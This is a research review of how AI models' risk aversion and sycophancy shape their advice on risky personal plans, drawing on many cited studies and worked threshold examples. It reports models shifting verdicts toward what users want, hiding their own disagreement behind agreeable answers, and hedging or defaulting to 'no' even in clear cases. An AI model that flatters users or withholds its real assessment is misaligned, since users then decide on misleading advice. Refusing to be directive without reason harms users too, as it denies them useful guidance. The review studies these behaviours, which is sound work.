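Most of the five models shifted their verdicts toward what the user wanted. The effect was stronger when the user wanted to stay put, with GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat shifting toward no in more than 70% of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most stable. This is direct evidence that a user's wishes can make a verdict on quitting a job or making a risky investment more cautious as well as more encouraging.

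Some of the shift toward "no" was unrelated to the user's wishes. When the second message only asked for a clear decision, about 40% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers became more negative, and across all the models, shifts toward "no" were more common than shifts toward "yes". Models may give a safer answer when asked a second time, which would overstate the effect of a user wanting to stay put and understate the effect of a user wanting to go ahead.

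A model may treat "Agree with me" as an instruction and follow it as it would a request to write more briefly, without changing its assessment of the plan. Few people would be so blunt when asking about a friend's company. The experiment recorded only the direction of each change, so a move from "no" to "probably no" counts the same as a complete reversal. All five models date from before the summer of 2025, so their successors may behave differently.

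Cahyono and Subramanian separately scored written answers to the same questions for safety, treating asking users questions as safe and telling them what to do as unsafe. Claude 3.5 Haiku got the lowest score for investments, 75%, partly because it firmly contradicted users who wanted to make clearly unsound investments. Anthropic's classifier would have rewarded the same firmness. An assistant's score can therefore depend on which kind of adviser the researchers prefer, and neither score measures whether the verdict suited the plan.

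Ariel and Laban tested whether assistants tell people about an obstacle they would rather not hear about. They wrote 230 situations and scored answers from 18 models for goal displacement, their term for warmth that takes the place of useful advice. They judged each response by whether it still answered the question without its purely supportive sentences.

In one situation, a 62-year-old has always dreamed of becoming an airline pilot. GPT-4o mini replied with encouragement and a list of steps but did not mention that US airline pilots must retire at 65. On questions with unrealistic goals, GPT-4o mini failed in this way 52.3% of the time and GPT-4o 30.8%. The newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini never did.

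Across 18 models, the failure rate was 13.0% for career questions and 3.8% for financial ones. These figures cover only questions with a hard constraint, and about half of those also involve a distressed user, such as someone who has just lost a job. A hard constraint such as a retirement age rules out a career whatever the user's attitude to risk, but whether a startup with a 50% chance of success is worth trying depends partly on that attitude.

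A smaller experiment shows that social pressure can affect an answer's tone without removing its substance. Ariel and Laban wrote 40 questions on ten topics, including a climb of Kilimanjaro by someone with type 1 diabetes. In some versions, the user applied pressure by pleading, saying they had already committed themselves or asking not to be criticized. A language model scored eight models' answers for sycophancy, defined as validating the user, accepting the user's framing or morally endorsing the user's choice.

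| | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, simple questions | 0.0% | 66.2% |
| Sycophancy, questions with a hidden obstacle | 35.0% | 83.8% |
| Displacement, simple questions | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Displacement, questions with a hidden obstacle | 7.5% | 7.5% |

Pressure made the answers much more sycophantic but hardly changed how often warmth replaced useful advice. An assistant can admire a climber's courage and still explain why the altitude is dangerous for someone with diabetes. Many of the more sycophantic answers may have changed only in tone, so the increase of 49 or 66 points does not measure the share of verdicts that changed. The softer tone could still affect how the user takes the warning, especially if it follows a paragraph of praise.

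How much a model gives way can also change quickly within a single product. OpenAI reported that it withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after the model began urging impulsive actions. Parikh notes that OpenAI later documented a training reward meant to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5. A rate measured in one version may therefore not apply to the next, although the results for stated decisions suggest that newer models still accommodate users.

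### The size of the shift for a risky plan

The 24-point increase for stated decisions is the best available figure for how far a user's wish moves a verdict, because it comes from many recent models and from users who favored each option in turn. That increase, from 48% to 72%, multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.8, which is close to the tripling in the earlier example of how training could reward agreement.

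As in that example, the user's wish would matter most when the model was otherwise undecided about a plan. If the model would otherwise endorse a plan 10% of the time, the wish would raise that only to about 24%. These estimates are rough, since 2.8 comes from averages across very different models and decisions, and nobody in those tests had $40,000 at stake.

The effect could be smaller in ordinary use, because an assistant that can write several paragraphs can acknowledge what the user wants and still advise against it, which a model limited to yes or no cannot do. It could also be larger, because a real user can return to the subject several times and add favorable details. Anthropic found twice the rate of sycophancy in conversations where people pushed back.

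None of these studies varied a plan's stated chance of success along with the user's wishes, so the 24-point increase cannot be converted into a change in the acceptance threshold. If a small improvement in a startup's odds can turn a model's no into a yes, the increase might correspond to lowering the threshold by only two or three percentage points, but it could correspond to twenty if the model barely responds to the odds.

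It is also unclear whether a wish to take a risk moves the verdict as much as a wish to avoid one. Parikh's average combines the two, so it would not reveal a model that readily supported users who wanted the corporate job but resisted those who wanted the startup. Models in Cahyono and Subramanian's experiment moved more toward no than toward yes, which suggests that this could happen. Parikh has published the models' replies, and with four from each of 106 models, there should be about 420 to users who had settled on the startup and as many to users who had settled on the corporation. Comparing how far each group's replies differ from those to its neutral question would give a first estimate of any imbalance.

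## Whether cautious verdicts reflect advice conventions, estimated odds or sound judgement

In Cahyono and Subramanian's experiment, models shifted toward "no" more often than toward "yes", sometimes when the user had only asked for a clearer answer. Risk aversion could cause this, but so could a habit of hedging, a preference for the status quo, or a low estimate of the plan's chances, and the cautious answer may also have been right.

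### Hedging when the case is clear

The most detailed evidence of an advice convention comes from relationship advice. Van Nuenen gave four models 11,565 posts from the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice and compared each reply with a top-voted human comment. A program counted words that point toward leaving, such as "divorce" and "walk away", and toward staying, such as "communicate" and "compromise". The leave ratio, which is the first count divided by the sum of both, was 0.58 for the human comments and ranged among the models from 0.20 for Ministral 8B to 0.40 for DeepSeek v3.2.

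The models used terms such as "red flag" about as often as the commenters did, so they seem to have noticed many of the same problems. But the commenters used about five phrases encouraging action for every one that validated feelings, while the models used about four validating phrases for every one that encouraged action.

Van Nuenen then picked out 153 posts, many about controlling partners or infidelity, on which at least 70% of the human comments favored leaving. The leave ratio was 0.87 for the top comments and between 0.34 and 0.57 for the models. If the models were cautious because they were uncertain, the gap should have narrowed in the clearest cases, but it widened as the commenters' agreement grew. Van Nuenen concludes that the models limit how directive they will be, however clear the situation is.

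That conclusion is less secure because van Nuenen selected these posts on the basis that people recommended leaving, which automatically raises the human ratio and widens the gap. A fairer comparison uses 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving harm, because that selection does not depend on the comments. In those posts, the ratio was 0.64 for people and 0.39 for the models. The models averaged about 0.30 across all posts, so their ratio rose by about 9 points on the harmful cases, compared with 6 for the human comments. The models did respond to the situation, but from a much lower starting point. Either a fixed habit of hedging or a high threshold for recommending that someone leave could produce that pattern.

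Counting words is also a crude way to measure a verdict. "Leave him. You don't have to communicate, compromise or forgive" would score only 0.25. Still, two people read 50 pairs of replies, and in the 20 pairs where both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favored leaving, they always agreed on which reply favored it more.

Another test suggests that much of the caution comes from the role the models were playing. Van Nuenen told them to answer a sample of 500 posts as a forum commenter would, and the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38% and the gap in hedging by 48%. DeepSeek began bluntly telling posters to break up, while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. The facts of each case had not changed, so the models could give firmer advice than they gave by default.

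These were small, inexpensive models, none from Anthropic, and they were not advising on money or careers. The forum is also an extreme standard, since its voters reward certainty. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counselors, to judge replies to 50 posts from a forum about self-discipline without knowing who had written them. The judges ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human replies, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. They judged how good the advice seemed, not what happened to people who followed it, but their preference is a reason not to treat every departure from Reddit's advice as a fault.

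### A bias against change

Models may also favor inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested this with moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a first study that compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did. 404 Media explains this bias as a preference for harm from not intervening over harm directly from one's own action.

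In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again. They also report a bias towards answering "no" in every model except GPT-4o, so those models' advice depended on whether the question asked about acting or refraining. The human participants did not show this second bias. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases persisted in the models when the dilemmas were closer to everyday life.

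For most risky plans, a bias against change leads to the same advice as risk aversion, because the plan is the gamble and staying put is safe. The advice differs when staying put is the greater risk. Suppose a user's employer is in trouble. If she stays, she has an even chance of earning $100,000 or $40,000 next year, and another company has offered her a secure $72,000. The new job pays more on average and carries no risk, so the risk-neutral adviser and both of the risk-averse ones from the startup example would tell her to take it. If an assistant tells her to stay, risk aversion cannot be the reason.

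Asking the question both ways separates a bias against change from a habit of saying no:

| Tendency | New job is riskier: "Should I leave?" | Old job is riskier: "Should I leave?" | Old job is riskier: "Should I stay?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | No | Yes | No |
| Bias against change | No | No | Yes |
| Habit of saying no | No | No | No |
| Habit of hedging | No firm answer | No firm answer | No firm answer |

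Most studies of advice on risky plans resemble the first column, where the first three tendencies give the same answer.

It is uncertain how far the results from moral dilemmas apply to decisions about a career or a startup. In a dilemma, the adviser may be reluctant to harm a third person, whereas someone who changes jobs bears most of the consequences herself. The models tested on the dilemmas are also several generations old. Parikh found that 106 models usually said yes when users asked neutrally whether they should go with an option, which does not fit a general habit of saying no. Those models could still be biased against change, since Parikh averaged over both options, which would hide such a bias.

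### Whether models expect startups to succeed

Wang, Ihlamur and Alican (2024) found in *SSFF* that language models of that time consistently predicted startup success too often, and attributed this largely to the models accepting founders' claims about themselves.

More recent results are mixed. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) tested three Gemini models on launches from Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products and visitors vote on them. The models estimated the chance that a company would raise a Series A round, usually its first large investment from venture capital funds, within 18 months. They saw eleven facts about each launch, such as its category, votes and team size, but no names or descriptions. The prompt also gave the share of launches that lead to such a round, 0.78%.

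If the models had used that figure well, their estimates should have averaged about 0.78%, the recorded success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.3%, or 1.7 times that rate, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.5%, or about 0.6 times. Ihlamur and colleagues suggest that the newer models' training may have overcorrected for earlier overconfidence, but they did not test this. The recorded rate is uncertain because it comes from a commercial database that misses some companies and funding rounds. If the database missed two in five of the successful companies, the real rate would be 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would then be right on average, and the newer models' estimates would be even further below the real rate.

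Errors of this size can disguise a model's attitude to risk. Suppose an assistant multiplies the true odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), by a factor *k*, and recommends a plan when its estimate reaches its threshold *t*. The true chance of success at which it starts to recommend the plan is *p**, where

*p**/(1 − *p**) = (1/*k*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

For very unlikely events, multiplying the odds is almost the same as multiplying the probability, so 0.6 and 1.7 can be used as values of *k*. The table applies them to the three advisers in the startup example.

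| Adviser's attitude | Underestimates the odds (*k* = 0.6) | Estimates them correctly | Overestimates the odds (*k* = 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 45% | 33% | 23% |
| Logarithmic utility | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Relative risk aversion of 3 | 81% | 72% | 60% |

A risk-neutral adviser who is pessimistic about startups gives almost the same verdicts as an accurate one with logarithmic utility. If the most cautious adviser is optimistic, its verdicts are hard to distinguish from those of a pessimistic adviser with logarithmic utility. Researchers who saw only the verdicts could therefore miss a strong aversion to risk if an optimistic forecast offset it. Nobody has shown that the Gemini models make errors of the same size about ventures with roughly even odds, so the table only illustrates the problem and doesn't measure it in any assistant.

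The direction of the error may depend on what the user provides. The models in PHBench saw only numbers, but someone asking about her friend's startup will probably repeat his pitch. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 studies, points out that a question such as "Why will my sleep app for college students succeed?" can lead a model to list reasons for success and overlook weaknesses. The user's enthusiasm could then both raise the model's estimate of the odds and make the model more likely to agree with her.

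Checking a proposal's claims before judging it seems to improve the verdict. Qu (2026), in *From Ideas to Actions*, built a system that compares the claims with public evidence about the proposal's market and competitors. On 396 companies it scored 0.63, while a language model without these checks scored 0.27. A perfect score is 1, and false predictions of success lower the score more than missed successes do. The model could have scored low by predicting success too often or by missing companies that succeeded, so the result does not show that it was too optimistic.

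Other studies are more favorable to unaided models. Lu and colleagues cite work by Felipe Csaszar and others in which models' evaluations of business plans correlated positively with those of experienced investors. However, the correlation is little evidence of how high or low the models' estimates are overall. Adding 20 percentage points to every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged but could turn many verdicts from no to yes.

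Models can also be too sure of their forecasts without leaning toward success or failure. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on real events. The average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy ranged from 12 to almost 40 percentage points. Only Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, did better than someone who gave every event a 40% chance. An overconfident assistant might tell one user that her startup will almost certainly fail and another that his will almost certainly succeed.

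A correction based on a model's estimates for startups may not work for other plans. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's estimates within a domain are often consistently too high or too low, and that good performance on one prediction task is a poor guide to performance on another, even within the same data set. An assistant could underestimate the odds of success for restaurants and overestimate them for software companies, or estimate both accurately and still misjudge how often people regret moving abroad.

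### What a correct verdict would be

A plan's outcome does not show whether the verdict on it was sound. If an adviser recommends a hundred startups that each have a 60% chance of success, about 40 will fail, and those failures do not show that the advice was bad. A verdict is sound if it follows from a reasonable estimate of the odds, the real stakes and the user's risk tolerance.

The stakes depend partly on how easily the user can reverse her decision. Suppose she earns $80,000 a year and wants to leave her job to found a company. Over five years she would earn $400,000 by staying. If the company succeeds, she earns $1 million over the same period. If it fails and she is stuck with it for all five years, she earns $100,000. An adviser with logarithmic utility, looking only at these earnings, should require a chance of success of

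*p* = ln(400/100) / ln(1000/100) ≈ 60%

Now suppose she would know after a year whether the company was failing, having earned $20,000, and could then return to a job at her old salary. A failed attempt would leave her with $340,000, and the threshold would fall to

*p* = ln(400/340) / ln(1000/340) ≈ 15%

At a 20% chance of success, the same adviser would tell her to stay in the first case and to go in the second. If returning meant a 10% pay cut, the threshold would rise to about 22% and the adviser would again tell her to stay. An assistant that assumes she cannot return may therefore seem very risk-averse when it has only misjudged how much she would lose if the startup failed. Asking how easily people in her field find work again would help her more than a general warning that most startups fail.

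*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) also provides some evidence about how people fare after taking such steps. Levitt set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin to decide. The study recorded 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them about quitting a job, and surveyed participants two and six months later. People who make changes usually differ from those who do not, but the coin toss determined the advice at random, so Levitt could estimate the effect of the change itself.

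The coin did influence people. On important questions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, about 56% did what it had told them, so someone whose coin favored a change was about 12 percentage points more likely to make one. To estimate the effect of a change on happiness, Levitt divided two differences:

effect of a change = (average happiness after "change" − average happiness after "stay") / (share who changed after "change" − share who changed after "stay")

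For example, if the group told to change ended up 0.12 points happier on average than the other group, and the share of its members who made a change was 12 percentage points higher, each extra change would have added one point on average. This assumes that the coin affected happiness only by affecting what people did.

After two months, the estimated effect for important decisions was positive but not statistically significant. After six months, it was significant and large, at about one standard deviation. Quitting a job had a very large positive effect, although the estimates for single questions are imprecise. Levitt argues that people who are truly undecided should be equally well off on average whichever option they choose, and infers that people may be too cautious about major changes.

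This is evidence against an assistant treating staying put as the safe default for users who are equally torn. It also complicates the idea that an assistant should simply match the caution its users express, since some might be happier if they were bolder.

The participants were unusual, however. Most had heard of the study through the *Freakonomics* books' blog and podcast or similar media, they tended to be young and male, and all were willing to consult a coin toss about a decision. Response rates also differed. Based on reports from friends and relatives, about 86% of those who followed the coin toss completed the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who did not. Levitt thinks such biases probably exaggerate the coin's influence on decisions, but sees less reason to expect a strong bias in the estimated effect on happiness.

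An average gain also does not show how many people ended up worse off, which a risk-averse user would most want to know. Six months is also a short time to judge a venture that could cost someone 40% of her savings. The results apply best to people who cannot decide about a change they could survive, and they give little support for encouraging a user who has good reason to doubt her friend's company.

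### When caution counts as carry-over

Caution is carry-over from the model's own risk aversion only if it remains once the odds, the stakes and the user's risk tolerance are fixed. Stating the odds is not enough to fix them. The Gemini models drifted away from a base rate that was in their instructions, and an assistant told that a startup has a 60% chance of success may discount the figure because it came from the founder. A researcher can ask the model for its own estimate and exclude cases where it differs from the stated one. The stakes can be just as hard to fix. For example, an assistant may assume that a failed investment would also end a friendship, which is a reason for caution that the dollar amounts don't include.

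Suppose the user explains all this and her threshold is again 46%, but the assistant still advises against investing even though it agrees that the chance of success is 60%. If it would say yes at 75%, it is not hedging regardless of the odds. If it also recommends leaving a job when staying is riskier, a bias against change does not explain its answer. The remaining explanation is that the assistant's threshold is too high for this user.

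Even that threshold might not come from the model's attitude to its own risks. Kimi K3, for instance, was cautious in the token game only when it chose for a human. A model like that could pass every one of these checks while still applying a belief about how people in general feel about risk, even after the user said they felt differently. To call the excess caution carry-over, a researcher would also have to show that it rises and falls with how cautious the model is when it chooses for itself.

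## What happens when caution and agreement act together

A model's caution and its tendency to agree oppose each other only when the user wants to take the risk. If the user wants a reason not to take it, both push the model toward advising against the plan.

### One startup and three users

Suppose the user considering the $40,000 investment has the same risk tolerance as the logarithmic adviser, so a 46% chance of success is enough for her. Based on its own attitude to risk, the assistant would require 72%. Suppose also that the assistant's tendency to agree moves its threshold 26 points in whichever direction favors the answer she wants. Nobody has measured this shift, so the example assumes a size that exactly cancels the assistant's caution when the user is eager.

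| User's lean | Assistant's threshold | Compared with her own threshold | Verdict at a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 46% | Equal | Go ahead |
| Undecided | 72% | 26 points too high | Decline |
| Hesitant | 98% | 52 points too high | Decline |

The eager user gets advice that looks sound only because two errors, the model's excess caution and its tendency to agree with the user, cancel out. The model would tell the hesitant user to keep her money even if the startup had a 95% chance of success. Hesitation can indicate low risk tolerance, which would justify requiring a higher chance of success, but this user is only nervous about a loss she could bear.

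The example uses a simple additive model:

threshold = warranted level + carry-over − agreement × lean

*T* = *W* + *C* − *A* × *L*

*W* is the threshold that suits the user's stakes and risk tolerance, *C* is what the model's own attitude to risk adds, and *A* is the strength of the model's tendency to agree. The user's lean, *L*, is 1 if she is eager, 0 if undecided and −1 if hesitant. A risk-neutral model has a threshold of 33%, which makes *C* −13 points. Agreement would lower that threshold to only 7% for an eager user, making a bold model's advice worse for her.

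*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) found a similar offset in models' probability estimates. Atwell and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate how far each model should have revised an estimate after seeing new evidence, given the other probabilities it had stated. When GPT-4o mini had revised too little and then moved toward the user's opinion, its typical error fell by 0.171 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it had already revised too far, moving further toward the user's opinion raised the error by 0.132. They call the improvement a "right-for-the-wrong-reason" effect. It is partly arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is too low reduces the error unless the new estimate overshoots badly.

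### When the shift is not a fixed number of points

Shifting the threshold by a fixed number of points doesn't work near 0% or 100%. If agreement raised the hesitant user's threshold by 30 points, it would be 102%, which no startup could meet. Someone who would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of serious injury on a climbing course has a threshold of 99.9%. If that were lowered by 26 points, the assistant would recommend a course that seriously injures about a quarter of its students.

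Agreement more plausibly multiplies or divides the odds the assistant requires. A threshold of 72% means odds of about 2.6 to 1. Dividing those odds by three gives the eager user a threshold of about 46%, as before, but multiplying them by three gives the hesitant user 89% instead of 98%. If the assistant's caution also triples the odds of safety it requires for the climbing course, it would accept an injury risk of about 1 in 3,000 for an undecided user, 1 in 1,000 for an eager one and 1 in 9,000 for a hesitant one.

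The table applies this version to three other decisions. The assistant has a relative risk aversion of 3, and each user has logarithmic utility. The career change is the earlier example of leaving an $80,000 job with the option to return after a year. The purchase is $4,000 of equipment for a side business, with the same possible payoffs as the smaller startup investment.

| Plan | User's own threshold | Eager user | Undecided user | Hesitant user |
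|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 startup investment | 46% | 46% | 72% | 89% |
| Career change with a way back | 15% | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| $4,000 purchase | 35% | 17% | 37% | 64% |

For the purchase, the assistant's caution adds only about 3 points, so the verdict depends mostly on what the user wants. The assistant says yes to an eager buyer when her chance of success is half what she should require. The career change is worst for the hesitant user, who needs only a 15% chance of success, but the assistant would say no even at 50%.

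Agreement may also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left by default and shifted right by 0.060 to 0.092, on the study's scale, for a user described as a conservative Republican. Their leftward shifts for a user on the left were no larger than 0.017, and models that started further left moved further right. By analogy, a cautious model might have more room to move toward an eager user than toward a hesitant one, so the threshold for the hesitant user would stay close to 72%. But the models in Cahyono and Subramanian's experiment moved more readily toward "no", so the direction of any imbalance in advice on risky plans is uncertain.

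### If agreement overrides caution

The model's tendency to agree with users might instead replace its caution entirely once a user's wish is clear. It would then endorse the startup, the career change, the purchase and the climbing course to an eager user, however poor the odds, and advise a hesitant user against all four. Its attitude to risk would affect only its answers to users who revealed no preference.

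Models sometimes come close to this in personal disputes. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, gave models two accounts of the same conflict, one from each side. Before any extra training, the models cleared both narrators in 62.9% of the pairs, although they should have reached opposite verdicts.

However, *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that stronger wording can increase a model's agreement. It used pairs of prompts that pushed a model toward or away from the same answer. One set asked whether the writer of a Reddit post was at fault. Mistral Large 3 blamed the writer 3.2 times as often when the prompt suggested that the writer was "probably" at fault as when it suggested the opposite. With "certainly", the ratio rose to 4.4. If a clear wish simply switched caution off, the stronger wording should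 have made no further difference, so this result fits a gradual effect better, although the models could give only a one-word answer. More confident wording had the reverse effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 in debate questions, much as ending a question with "right?" did in Parikh's tests.

A user may also resist an agreeable assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions that included how to allocate an investment portfolio. Their chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, the gap between people leaning in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who talked to the chatbot than among those who did not. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect. The chatbot's information apparently influenced people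 more than its flattery did, so a hesitant user might learn enough from a discouraging answer to invest anyway.

The assistant needs to supply evidence that does not simply match the user's view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that even a rational person becomes surer of a mistaken belief if she treats examples chosen to fit it as independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths tested this by having people guess the rule behind a number sequence. Only 5.9% of those using an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw randomly chosen sequences that followed it. The same process could strengthen doubts. A nervous user who asks only how startups fail may become more certain that her friend's startup will fail.

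### If caution returns when the danger is high

Caution might also outweigh agreement once a plan is dangerous enough. The assistant would go along with an eager user's $4,000 purchase, and probably with a career change she could reverse. It would apply the full 72% threshold to the startup only if it treated losing 40% of her savings as a serious danger. It would hold the eager climber to the 1 in 3,000 limit instead of the 1 in 1,000 limit that suits her.

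In that case, a model's score on risk tests should predict its verdicts best for the most dangerous plans. A researcher who asked only about small purchases might find no relationship between the score and the verdicts.

The available evidence does not show a general cutoff. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a user's profile increased inappropriate agreement by 6.99 percentage points when the stakes were high and 6.94 when they were medium. Higher stakes strengthened the effect in some models, including GPT-4o mini, and weakened it in others, including Llama 4 Maverick. They measured stakes by how consequential the user's claim was, so models could still respond differently to a risk of death or financial ruin.

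### Why risk scores and verdicts might look unrelated

If most users reveal enthusiasm, agreement could hide the effect of a model's caution. Suppose a researcher compares a model with no carry-over to one with 26 points of carry-over. Both have the original 26-point shift for agreement, and the startup has a 60% chance of success.

| User's lean | Model without carry-over | Model with carry-over |
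|---|---|---|
| Eager | Go ahead (threshold 20%) | Go ahead (46%) |
| Undecided | Go ahead (46%) | Decline (72%) |
| Hesitant | Decline (72%) | Decline (98%) |

The two models give different verdicts only to undecided users. If 70% of users are eager, 20% are undecided and 10% are hesitant, the first model recommends the startup to 90% of them and the second to 70%. With no undecided users, the two would give identical verdicts. Under the additive model, risk scores could therefore correlate only weakly with verdicts in ordinary conversations, even if each language model's attitude to risk strongly affected its advice. A weak correlation would also appear if there were no carry-over, so it would not prove that masking had occurred.

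Testing plans with different odds could distinguish a model with carry-over from one without it. At a 30% chance of success, the model without carry-over would still recommend that the eager user invest, while the other would recommend that she decline. If agreement completely overrode caution, changing the odds would not distinguish them.

A more cautious model could even look bolder than a less cautious one if it agrees more strongly with users. For an eager user, an agreement shift of 40 points would lower the cautious model's threshold from 72% to 32%, while a shift of 10 points would lower the bolder model's threshold from 50% to 40%. A model could plausibly combine caution with strong agreement because alignment training may teach both.

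Agreement hides models' negative judgements in other kinds of advice. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgements of people's conduct and opinions with what the models told those people. When verdicts on disputes changed, they mostly went from blaming the user to excusing them. GPT-5 also stopped taking a position on 17.6% of the opinions it had independently disagreed with. A user who saw only the final answer would not know that the model had disagreed.

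### What might happen if developers reduced only sycophancy

If a developer removed the model's tendency to agree but not its caution, all three users would face a threshold of 72%. The model would get a perfect score on a sycophancy test, since the user's wish would no longer affect its verdict. The hesitant user would get better advice, but the eager user would lose the threshold that suited her.

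With the same mix of users as above, the average threshold would rise from about 56% to 72%, although only 46% is warranted. Reducing sycophancy alone could therefore make verdicts more cautious than users' interests warrant. This prediction depends on there being more eager users than hesitant ones, because the average would fall if most users were hesitant.

No published study appears to have measured excessive caution about risky plans before and after reducing sycophancy. The nearest comparison is Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiment on personal conflicts. They had a model identify other people the user's actions might affect and simulate which answers those people would reject. They then trained the model to prefer answers everyone could accept. After training, models sided with the user in 34.1% of the conflicts where Reddit readers had blamed the user, down from 75.0%.

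Qwen3-8B, the main model in the experiment, also became more likely to blame users whom readers had cleared. But when it judged both sides of the same conflict, it wrongly blamed both people about as often as it wrongly cleared both, so its errors did not lean toward criticism. On general requests for advice, its endorsement rate among answers that took a clear position fell from 82.6% to 48.6%, close to the human rate of 49.6%. The researchers had tuned their method to match the human rate on similar questions, so the close match is less reassuring than it looks. The method might also work differently for a startup, because a spouse or parent who would share the user's losses might object to the plan, and training the model to satisfy them could make it more cautious.

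Other methods can suppress agreement even when it is warranted. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) altered the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make it less agreeable. Its agreement fell by 89% on topics where it had agreed with both of two opposing opinions, and by 14% on correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. If sound plans were like established facts, the model would still endorse most of them after this change. A borderline startup is more like a matter of opinion, so the model might be much more likely to stop endorsing it.

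Reducing sycophancy could also make a model less responsive to what users say about themselves. An assistant trained to resist users might keep the same threshold for endorsing a risky plan even after learning that the user has $400,000 in savings. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models that more often adopt a user's position also more often adopt one from a reliable outside source, and warns that interventions may just make models stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) traces part of the problem to overlapping components inside the models. Its interventions often made models less likely to yield without good reason, but also less likely to change their minds when they should.

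This trade-off may be smaller in assistants that can reason at length. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that sycophancy and useful self-correction separate when models have enough room to finish reasoning. The training method in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reduced sycophancy, and the models still accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of users' correct suggestions, depending on the model. These tests used questions with right answers, so they do not show whether a model would still accept a user's account of how much risk she can bear.

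Telling a model not to be sycophantic is less dependable. Bhalla and Gligorić found that this instruction made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 toward disagreeing with users. Asking models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked better. It nearly eliminated sycophancy in most of the models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence when tested. For the startup, this method could give eager and hesitant users the same verdict, but a cautious model would still require a 72% chance of success from both.

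Removing only the caution would create the opposite problem. The thresholds would become 20% for the eager user, 46% for the undecided one and 72% for the hesitant one. The undecided user would get suitable advice, but the model would tell the eager user to invest in a startup with a 25% chance of success.

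## An experiment that would separate caution from agreement

To reduce one of these tendencies without worsening the other, a developer needs to know how strong each one is. Ordinary conversations don't show this, because users rarely state the odds and many reveal what they want. A researcher can instead write the users' messages, change one detail at a time, and find the chance of success at which the model's verdict changes from no to yes.

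### Measuring the acceptance threshold

Psychologists have asked people for acceptance thresholds since about 1960. Nathan Kogan and Michael Wallach's choice dilemmas are 12 short stories about someone who must choose between a safe option and a riskier one with a larger possible reward. According to UBC Sauder's *Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire (CDQ)*, respondents imagine that they are advising the main character and give the lowest chance of success at which they would choose the risk.

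*Risk Taking in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Michael, 1968) reprints the questions. In one, a physicist with a five-year appointment can work on a hard problem that would bring him high honors if he solved it, or on a series of easier, less important ones. Respondents tick the lowest chance of success that would make the hard problem worth attempting: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10. They can also tick a box that rejects the hard problem whatever the chances.

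Psychologists use the advice that respondents give someone else to assess the respondents' own attitudes to risk, which assumes that those attitudes carry over into the advice. An experiment on whether a model's attitude carries over can use the threshold as its outcome, but it needs a separate measure of the model's own attitude.

The original answer boxes are also too far apart. For the $40,000 startup, the risk-neutral adviser (threshold 33%) and the logarithmic one (46%) would both tick 5 in 10, while the adviser with a relative risk aversion of 3 (72%) would tick 9 in 10. The outcomes in the stories have no stated value either, so a high answer may only mean that the respondent cares little for scientific honors.

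Michael doubts that the questionnaire captures complex real-life decisions, partly because respondents face no consequences for their answers. The experiment in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups* used real stakes, letting people gain or lose money by solving problems. In *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, Runyan found that groups choosing a gamble for an outsider took similar risks whether the outsider was real or imaginary, which is some reassurance about hypothetical cases. But the groups took more risk when their decision was advisory than when it was binding. This is a reason to measure a model's advice directly instead of inferring it from gambles the model chooses on a person's behalf.

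*OASIS* (2024), a simulation of social interaction among up to a million language-model agents, includes a similar dilemma about a successful writer whose new novel could greatly improve her career or waste her time. A language model judges which of two answers is more extreme. The question does not state the chance of success, so the answers cannot reveal a threshold.

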